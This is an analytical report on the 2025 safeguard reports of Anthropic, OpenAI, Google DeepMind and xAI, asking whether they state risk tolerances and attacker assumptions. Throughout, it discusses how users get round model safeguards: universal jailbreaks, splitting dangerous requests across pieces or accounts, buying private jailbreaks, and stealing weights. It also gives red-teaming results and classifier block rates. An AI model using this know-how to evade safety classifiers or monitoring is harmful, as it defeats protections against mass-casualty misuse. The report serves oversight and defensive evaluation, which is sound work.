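# Missing risk tolerances and attacker assumptions in the 2025 safeguard reports of frontier AI companies

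## What a safeguard report has to show

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, which describes what the model can do and how the company tested it. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to argue in these documents that their strongest models might help someone make a biological weapon, but that protections around the models kept the danger low enough for release. A document or section of a system card that makes this argument is a safeguard report, and the statement that the protections are good enough is its sufficiency claim.

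Critics answered that the companies had not stated how much risk they would accept, which attacker the protections had to stop, or how much risk remained. To judge that complaint, a reader needs to know what a complete argument would contain.

### The change of argument in 2025

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it has no dangerous abilities, or accept that it may have them and argue that nobody will manage to use them for harm. Stein-Perlman, who keeps a scorecard of AI companies called AI Lab Watch, reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) that companies relied on the first argument until May 2025. By August, all four said that their best models might give substantial help to extremists, though not to states, and relied on safeguards to argue that the models were safe.

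Anthropic moved first. Every model it released before Claude Opus 4 ran under a baseline it calls AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). At the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic explained that this meant training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and defending the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against opportunistic thieves. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below its danger threshold for ASL-2 to suffice. It could not rule out that Opus 4 needed more, so it activated stricter protections, called ASL-3. At the same launch, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

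The other three companies followed within three months.

| Model | Developer | Date | How the developer classed its biological abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | Treated as "High" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind | 1 August 2025 | At an early alert level, more study needed |
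| GPT-5 (its reasoning model) | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Treated as "High" |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Released 9 July 2025; model card 20 August | Above human experts on biology tests |

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had placed in its "High" class for biological risk. Grok 4 has two dates because xAI released the model on 9 July, according to Microsoft's model catalogue, and six weeks later published the card that described its biological abilities and the filters xAI had added in response.

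The models may have become dangerous before the companies changed their argument. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies had asserted but not shown that the previous generation (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro) lacked dangerous abilities. By then, leading models were outscoring almost all expert virologists on test questions from their own specialties.

Three of the four companies presented their new safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. OpenAI wrote in both its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) left the final assessment to further study. Acting before the evidence was in was sensible, but it left the argument incomplete.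 A company that has not settled how much danger a model would pose without safeguards has no starting figure for working out how much danger remains with them, so it can only assume the worst or leave the amount open.

### Frameworks and reports

A safeguard report concerns one release. It is based on the company's framework, a standing policy that sets out in advance which abilities would worry the company and what it will do when a model acquires them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had one in December 2025. The policies include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability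 at which the company must strengthen its protections.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy, in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the similarly named *Frontier Safety Framework Report*, from November 2025, the company applied that policy to a single model, Gemini 3 Pro.

A company may state an assumption about attackers in its framework and leave it out of the report, so a fair check for missing information has to cover both the report and the version of the framework in force at the time. Google DeepMind, for example, assessed Deep Think against a threshold that concerned help to a "low-resourced actor" and a "mass casualty event". Within two months of the Deep Think card, the company had widened its description of the attacker. The corresponding threshold in the September revision of its framework, which METR quotes, covers "low to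 medium resourced actors" and harm "at severe scale".

### The steps of a complete argument

Suppose an engineer declares a town's river wall sufficient. Nobody can check that claim until someone has specified which flood the wall must hold back and what chance of overflow is acceptable. A wall that holds back the flood of an ordinary wet winter may be far too low for the worst flood in a century. If the chance of overflow is 1 per cent in any year, the chance of at least one overflow in thirty years is about 26 per cent. The town council might accept that risk for a playing field but not for a hospital.

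The same holds for the claim that safeguards have "sufficiently reduced" a risk, which paraphrases wording that varied between companies. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is the closest to it. Anthropic wrote that its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, Google DeepMind wrote that its mitigations "address the risks we have identified", and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) puts the overall risk of malicious use at "low". Each company's wording needs to be read in its own context because the claims differ. For example, robustness is a property of the safeguards, while "low" describes the risk itself.

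To give any of these claims a checkable meaning, a developer has to supply seven things:

1. The harm it fears, and how large that harm would be.
2. The attacker: skill, money, time and access to the model, and how many such people there are.
3. The uplift, meaning how much the model without safeguards would improve that attacker's chance of success over what other available tools already offer.
4. The chance that the attacker defeats the safeguards and still gets useful help.
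5. The residual risk, which is what remains when the safeguards are working as they do in practice.
6. The risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept, ideally as a probability of a harm of a given size over a given time.
7. The decision to release the model, change its safeguards or hold it back, with the comparison between residual risk and tolerance that led to it.

Everything from the uplift onwards depends on who the attacker is. A filter that stops a student with no laboratory experience may do little against a specialist who lacks one detail. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares its members' policies as of May 2025. The policies all agreed on only one attacker, a person or small group with little scientific training. Several companies also had thresholds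 for trained experts or state programmes. Anthropic's definition was unusually specific, assuming people with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. Even that definition does not include an estimate of how many such people might try.

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. Fixing the year keeps measured uplift from shrinking just because other tools have improved, but the Frontier Model Forum pointed out that a fixed year matches the real situation less well as time passes. The Forum also conceded that "significant" uplift, on which all the thresholds depend, has no agreed definition, so each developer uses its own judgement. An attacker who gains knowledge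 from a model still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make a weapon, and a complete argument has to include the chance of failure at those steps too.

Developers can gather more direct evidence on the chance of defeating the safeguards than on any other step. A user who wants forbidden answers will try a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's training to refuse. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most forbidden questions in a field. It reasoned that making a weapon takes many exchanges over a long period, so one leaked fact matters much less than a dependable way of getting answers. The main defence is a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs and outputs and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Developers test the safeguards together by red teaming, which means having people or programs try to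 break them.

Developers usually stack several imperfect safeguards. For this to work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the layers should fail for unrelated reasons. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten, independently of each other, about one request in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguise fools both, the figure stays near one in ten. Attackers also look for weaknesses. The Forum noted that people can get around filters by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. It declined to recommend a best combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to new attacks. A list of layers is therefore weak evidence by itself. A reader also needs to know how the layers performed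 together and which attackers they were tested against.

The design of the companies' frameworks largely explains why the reports lack a risk tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state an unacceptable level of risk in terms of likelihood and severity. Companies mostly chose capability thresholds because they are easier to measure. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to judge whether it has added enough. For that, the policies use vague terms. In the passages METR collected, Anthropic's required safeguards are meant to bring risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI will not deploy a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

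Companies have a good reason not to publish a precise probability. The Forum described risk thresholds as the direct measure of risk but hard to apply reliably, because any estimate of a future attack is so uncertain. A company can still give a rough range and explain how it arrived at it. Uncertainty is a much weaker reason for leaving the attacker vague, since a company can describe an attacker in words.

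### Stolen weights and the RAND security levels

So far the attacker has been a customer who reaches the model through an app or an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer can filter and monitor this traffic. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and strip out its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, so expense would hardly deter anyone who already had the weights. A safeguard report therefore needs separate arguments for misuse through the API and for theft.

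For theft, RAND supplied a common vocabulary. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the thief each should stop.

| Level | Thief it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
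| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

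Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the 2025 reports, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counted among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the scheme from model weights to the research ideas behind a model.

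A company that claims one of these levels is saying which attackers it can stop, so outsiders can argue about whether it chose the right ones. Google DeepMind claimed SL2 for Deep Think. Stein-Perlman found the claim credible but thought models that capable needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. The Forum's taxonomy sorts safeguards against misuse through the API by how they work rather than by whom they would stop, so a company can use it without specifying which attackers it has in mind.

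RAND's security levels do not set a risk tolerance. RAND wrote that a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" a crime syndicate, but gave no probability. It also cautioned that when many groups of the same strength attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single attempt. RAND left it to others to decide which level a given model requires.

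## Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic published two reports on Claude Opus 4's protections when it launched the model. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the argument about misuse by customers, and the companion report on activating ASL-3 contains the argument about theft of the model's weights. Before publishing the safeguards report, Anthropic removed proprietary details, information that could help attackers, and analyses it was still refining.

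### The standard and Anthropic's reading of it

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force at the launch. For ASL-3, it requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous abilities. To show this, Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria, which cover threat modelling, layered defences, red teaming, fast repair, monitoring, trusted users and copies of the model that run on other companies' systems.

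Two of the criteria imply a risk tolerance. Anthropic must show through red teaming that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. It must also specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is within "the accepted risk range". The policy has no figure for either phrase. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for red teaming, because the right mark depends on how well it can monitor the model and fix weaknesses.

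In the safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged that its standard had several reasonable interpretations and explained the one it had chosen. It would identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It set no numerical target because nobody has yet shown from observation that AI helps people do this. The risk, it wrote, "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Anthropic concluded that it could not confidently state the chance of a catastrophe or the expected damage.

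Anthropic set no minimum for "significant", and uncertainty about the overall risk does not explain why. The company considered two stricter readings, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring its safeguards to work every time. It rejected both because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. It did not discuss milder options, such as requiring that a skilled attacker need at least a certain number of hours to find a universal jailbreak, or that public jailbreaks work on no more than a certain share of days. Anthropic had test results on the first and forecast the second.

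Without a minimum, the conclusion that the safeguards suffice rests on a comparison with the past. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. By May 2025, according to the company, this had become "significantly more difficult" for models under ASL-3. Such an improvement does not establish that the safeguards are strong enough.

In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic set a numerical threshold for a test of dangerous capabilities, but it set no comparable threshold for the safeguards. The test had 33 questions about biological weapons. A model would reach the threshold by matching or beating experts on at least 27 of them, and Opus 4 beat the experts on 17. Anthropic used this threshold even though it considered the human grading unreliable. It changed its approach in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy introduced Risk Reports that,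 according to Anthropic (2026), "quantify risk" across its deployed models.

In 2025, Anthropic itself decided whether the obstacles were significant enough. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, make this decision and then inform the board. The policy also provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards were good enough.

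### The attacker

The attacker in Anthropic's argument has a basic background in science or engineering, such as an undergraduate degree, and no weapons expertise. Anthropic expected such a person to need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. It formed this view after consulting the professional services firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the experts at a Frontier Model Forum workshop. Based on those consultations, Anthropic described making such a weapon as a process that demands knowledge and skill, often fails and tends to have one or more bottlenecks.

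This view of the attacker led Anthropic to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. The company worried most about those it calls highly effective, which leave the model's answers nearly as detailed and accurate as they would be without safeguards.

Perrigo's *Time* article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes a plainer description of the attacker from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Kaplan spoke of "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Kaplan also indicated how large a harm the company had in mind, which the safeguards report does not. He said Anthropic was aiming narrowly at the worst weapons, those that could start a pandemic, and not at every biological weapon that might kill people on a smaller scale.

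The classifiers also left out some weapons that the standard concerns. At launch, according to Anthropic, they covered only biological weapons, not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The company was still considering whether to extend them.

Neither document specifies how skilled the attacker is assumed to be at jailbreaking. This skill is separate from knowledge of biology, and a computer science graduate who has never studied biology fits Anthropic's description well. The policy does assume that attackers have "funding" but gives no amount, although the amount determines whether they could buy a jailbreak or hire someone to find one.

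Anthropic listed the number of potential attackers among the uncertainties it would keep under review. This number can greatly affect the risk that an attack succeeds. If each attacker independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 per cent with ten attackers and 63 per cent with a thousand.

Anthropic did not publish its full account of potential attackers. In a table that matches its evidence to the policy's criteria, Anthropic wrote only that details of its threat models are "internal only". It explained in the companion report that publishing them might make attempts at misuse more likely. This is a good reason to withhold which weapons worry the company most and where attackers usually fail, but it applies much less to a budget, a level of jailbreaking skill or a rough count of attackers. The policy requires a "compelling case" that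 the company has mapped the threats, and readers outside Anthropic cannot tell whether it made one.

### Seven routes to sustained help

Anthropic considered seven ways in which its attacker might get sustained help from the model.

| Route | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Use an effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find by searching the internet | The likeliest route, but such jailbreaks will rarely be available |
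| 2. Find an effective universal jailbreak alone and keep it private | Unlikely, because the attacker must find it well before researchers and other users do |
| 3. Get a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Unlikely, because the seller must keep it from Anthropic and the buyer risks detection |
| 4. Exploit a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Unlikely, because Anthropic vets and monitors these customers and watches for leaked access keys |
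| 5. Steal the weights for private use | Very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| 6. Use an unprotected copy that another thief has spread | Unlikely, because theft is hard and Anthropic would probably notice the copy and act to shut it down |
| 7. Ask questions that look harmless but help with a weapon | Unlikely, because Anthropic designed the classifiers to block such attempts |

Anthropic focused on public jailbreaks because they were already common. Widely known jailbreaks worked on most AI models without classifiers of this kind, so an attacker could choose among several models.

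Anthropic's defense against private jailbreaks relied on honest researchers finding the same weaknesses first. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for each universal jailbreak reported. The top reward works out to $520 an hour if the work takes a skilled person 50 hours. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and ran more powerful classifiers afterward to spot jailbreaks that the live ones had missed. Perrigo reported that the bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak by the launch. Anthropic fixed the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

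This defence works only if somebody else finds the same weakness in time, or if monitoring exposes the attacker's conversations. Someone who finds an unusual jailbreak and tells nobody could keep using it longer. Anthropic called this unlikely but did not estimate the probability.

The company had less support for dismissing questions that only look harmless. It cited what the classifiers are meant to do but no test of how often they do it, even though splitting up a dangerous request is a known way to get around filters. Anthropic also did not combine its judgements on the six separate routes, and the chance that at least one succeeds can be considerable even if each is unlikely to.

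Anthropic left two kinds of threat out of its main analysis. The first is an attacker who needs only a little help. For example, a non-expert could quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone over several months. Anthropic thought that people with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice, but it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely an attack with only brief help was. The second is an attacker who pursues a kind of weapon that the classifiers do not target. Anthropic believed that its safeguards gave some protection against both threats, though less than against those it had focused on, and it did not read the standard as requiring strong assurance against either.

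### What the tests measured

Most of the evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find comes from a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader compared each answer with a list of expected details. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four went on to get answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

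A method that worked on some questions did not automatically work on the rest. People who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of work to get the last one. They also saw the grader's score for each attempt, which a real attacker would not. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. In an earlier study, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a similar system. None found a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, drew out as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

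Needing fifty hours for a jailbreak would stop someone who acts on impulse, but the attacker in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. Whether the classifiers are a significant obstacle therefore depends partly on whether that attacker is as good at jailbreaking as the four people who succeeded, and Anthropic made no assumption about that. The low success rate, about 1 per cent of those who passed the first question, is also less reassuring than it seems, because one person who succeeds can publish the method for everyone else.

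Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed classifiers might be less robust than these results implied. They were smaller than the ones in the challenge, and Anthropic had aimed to wrongly block fewer requests, which can mean letting more dangerous ones through. They also covered biological weapons, and Anthropic's research had shown that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. Few people had practised against such classifiers by early 2025, and Anthropic expected attackers to learn.

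Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, passing answers scored on average 59 to 75 per cent of what a model without safeguards scored. On the other question, they scored slightly higher than that model. Anthropic pointed out that the format of the challenge probably explained much of the gap, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark and had no reason to improve their answers.

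For the classifiers it meant to use on Opus 4, Anthropic reported the following automated tests.

| Material Anthropic gave the classifiers | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a difficult virology test | 72.3% |
| Prompts from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions altered with known jailbreaks, about 10,000 examples in all | 99.7% |
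| Attacks from bounty testing of an early version that had drawn out substantial detail | 98.3% |

The lowest figures are the least worrying because WMDP and VCT exclude the most dangerous material. Classifiers that target only that material should let many of the questions in these benchmarks through.

The 98.3 per cent figure is more useful because Anthropic could compare it with its previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak and blocked 93.1 per cent of the same attacks. The share that got through therefore fell from 6.9 to 1.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the new classifiers handled known attacks better than the old ones. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because an attacker keeps trying until something works rather than picking at random from a list of known methods. A classifier that blocks 99.7 per cent of known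 attempts may still fail every time someone uses a new method.

Anthropic therefore also relied on fast repair. When someone reports a jailbreak, it can use a language model to generate variations and train the classifier to recognise them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from past red teaming, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked in one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected some attacks to get round this kind of repair and need weeks or months of new work.

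A small trial in an appendix bears most directly on residual risk, because it measured what an attacker gains after getting past the safeguards. The 24 participants had STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology, and had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between those two.

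Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had removed much of the model's ability, and warned readers not to assume that other jailbreaks would do the same. A trial with eight people in each group can easily miss a moderate benefit, so the result does not show that the jailbreak was no help. Technical faults also delayed the jailbreak group at first, and Anthropic gave its members an extra day to compensate. More importantly, the attacker Anthropic assumes has weeks or months to work around poor answers, while the trial allowed 16 hours. Even so, the trial is direct evidence that a person can defeat the safeguards and still get much less help than an unguarded model would give.

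### One day in five to ten

Anthropic made one numerical forecast of how often its safeguards would fail. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10 to 20 per cent of days, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year.

Such a figure depends on how often new jailbreaks become public and how long each one keeps working. For example, if one appeared every 20 days and Anthropic took two to four days to repair it, a working jailbreak would be available on 10 to 20 per cent of days. Anthropic did not publish a calculation, but it gave reasons for expecting a low figure, including the difficulty of finding jailbreaks and its ability to notice and repair them. It also thought that few people would want them, since the classifiers block only a narrow range of topics and legitimate users can apply for exemptions.

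To turn the forecast into a probability of harm, a reader would need to know how many attackers are looking for a jailbreak, how many would find one in time, how much the model would help them, and how often they would make and use a weapon. Anthropic supplied none of these estimates. The forecast also leaves out private jailbreaks, misused exemptions and stolen weights.

The protection implied by the figure depends on how long an attacker needs help. Suppose a jailbreak is available on 10 per cent of days, at random. Someone who needs help on 30 days in a row will almost never get it, but someone who needs only one day has about a 96 per cent chance of finding one within a month. If the year's available days instead fell in a single block of about five weeks, even an attacker who needed a month of help could get it. The forecast is therefore weak evidence of protection against attackers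 who need only short bursts of help, a case Anthropic had provisionally left out of its main analysis. Against them, most of the remaining protection would come from jailbreaks tending to make answers worse.

This forecast comes closest, of everything Anthropic published in May 2025, to the advance evidence that Anthropic's policy asks for. The company could count the days on which a public jailbreak worked and compare the total with its forecast. But it did not treat the figure as a limit. It thought it would very likely notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than forecast, and would then "consider costly remediations", but it described its list of possible responses as examples, not commitments. It did commit to having the Responsible Scaling Officer investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument.

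In *Claude 4 You*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 a reasonable reaction. Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic had a reasonable plan and decent evidence that its safeguards were fairly robust, and rated its account above OpenAI's. But Stein-Perlman considered neither account a full and valid safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. This seems right for Anthropic. Its tests support the claim that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, but a safety case must show that the risk is at an acceptable level, and Anthropic had not defined that level.

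### Theft of the weights

Anthropic was more explicit about who might steal its model weights than about its customers. It said it had implemented its ASL-3 security standard, which requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

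Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. For example, employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. The company had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a low enough limit would give Anthropic time to detect a theft, but this control was still preliminary in May 2025. Security staff made up 5.2 per cent of employees, just within the 5 to 10 per cent expected under the standard.

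The main dispute is about insiders. The standard covers employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes anyone who has such access or can request it. Anthropic calls such a person a "sophisticated insider", where "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. The standard is therefore weaker on insiders than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

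Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor. In the policy's changelog, it reasoned that the danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights.

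This is the closest Anthropic came to an assumption about the number of attackers, but it fits poorly with the company's own list of routes. In the sixth route, one employee who stole and published the weights would give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Separately, Anthropic may well be right that an employee is unlikely to do this.

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman agreed that protection against criminal gangs and corporate spies would be adequate for 2025 models, if Anthropic really had it, but found the exclusion dubious. The exclusion probably covers many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains that person's access, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the earlier standard. The only reasons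 Anthropic has given are those in its changelog.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a related objection in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. Anthropic's policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argued that such a team at one of these companies could, with a senior executive's approval, reach the machines and extract the weights. Habryka put the chance of an attempt within a year at about 6 per cent and did not think Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

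Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario, because people at a partner company with authorised access also count as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas other readers of the policy had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access.

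The exchange shows that a security claim can depend heavily on how one word is defined, even when a company has named the attackers it is defending against. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He also concluded that the current version was probably too detailed, because a company can hardly know in advance which specifics will matter most for reducing risk. A less detailed policy would be easier to follow, but it would also have given Habryka less to check.

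## OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025

The 15 April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force when the company released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Unlike Anthropic's safeguards report, it specifies the size of the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

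A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond OpenAI's 2021 baseline, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI may release such a model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concludes in both system cards that its safeguards meet this standard, so the strength of its argument depends on what "sufficiently minimize" means.

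### The meaning of "sufficiently minimize"

Under the framework, OpenAI's staff work through the plausible ways the harm could come about and match each with protections. For every safeguard, they also choose a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it has to reach. They then write an internal Safeguards Report, which should include:

- the ways the harm could happen, each matched to safeguards and security controls
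- details of how well the safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews this report together with one on the model's abilities. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who are leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. That person can also decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

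On paper, OpenAI asks its staff for almost everything a complete argument needs, including the residual risk, but it gives them no level to compare that risk with. Its framework mentions keeping residual risks "at acceptable levels" and stopping malicious users before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm", without defining either phrase.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected to this gap. The kinds of safeguards OpenAI listed against misuse seemed fine, but it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Stein-Perlman also found the danger threshold loose, because it could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to make a weapon or 100 per cent.

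In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the new version as an improvement on this point, promising "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks in practice. The procedure did become stricter, because staff must now measure each safeguard against a threshold. But OpenAI did not publish the thresholds in the framework, and a threshold for one safeguard does not determine how much risk may remain once all the safeguards are in place.

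The earlier version of the framework required safeguards to lower a model's risk from "High" to "Medium" before release, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI checked this by rerunning its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards. This was a poor check, because a safeguarded model will refuse a plain question and score badly even if a jailbreak would restore the ability. OpenAI called the approach flawed and dropped it, along with the "Medium" level, saying the level had played no part in how it ran the process. The new version has better ways of measuring safeguards but no named level for them to reach. Mowshowitz called the new rules a "rather large retreat on the commitments", but accepted that little had changed in practice, because both versions allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model with safeguards around it. He also doubted that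 such layered defences would hold for long.

The amount of risk OpenAI will accept can also depend on its competitors. If another developer releases a "High" model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but they don't specify a maximum amount of harm.

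### The attackers OpenAI had in mind

Each system card contains a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI described two scenarios in which someone might use ChatGPT agent to cause biological harm, and kept both for GPT-5. In one, the model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. In the other, it helps experts create, modify and deploy such threats. The framework's "High" threshold concerns only novices. OpenAI added the expert scenario because the specialists it consulted were worried about it.

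Including experts among the possible attackers makes misuse harder to block, because experts' questions can look like ordinary research. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. It based this on a detailed map of the steps someone might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and outside experts checked the map.

OpenAI also drew up profiles of attackers with different motives, resources and abilities, but did not publish them. It acknowledged that its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and promised to revisit those assumptions as conditions changed. The cards describe roughly how much biology OpenAI assumed the attackers understand and how long they would keep trying, but not how much money they have, how good they are at jailbreaking, or how many there might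 be.

The division into novices and experts may also miss the people the model helps most. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They expected it to be especially useful to graduate students and to researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. In their view, an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI's definition of a novice, anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", includes such a person but also many much weaker attackers.

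### A strong claim and its exceptions

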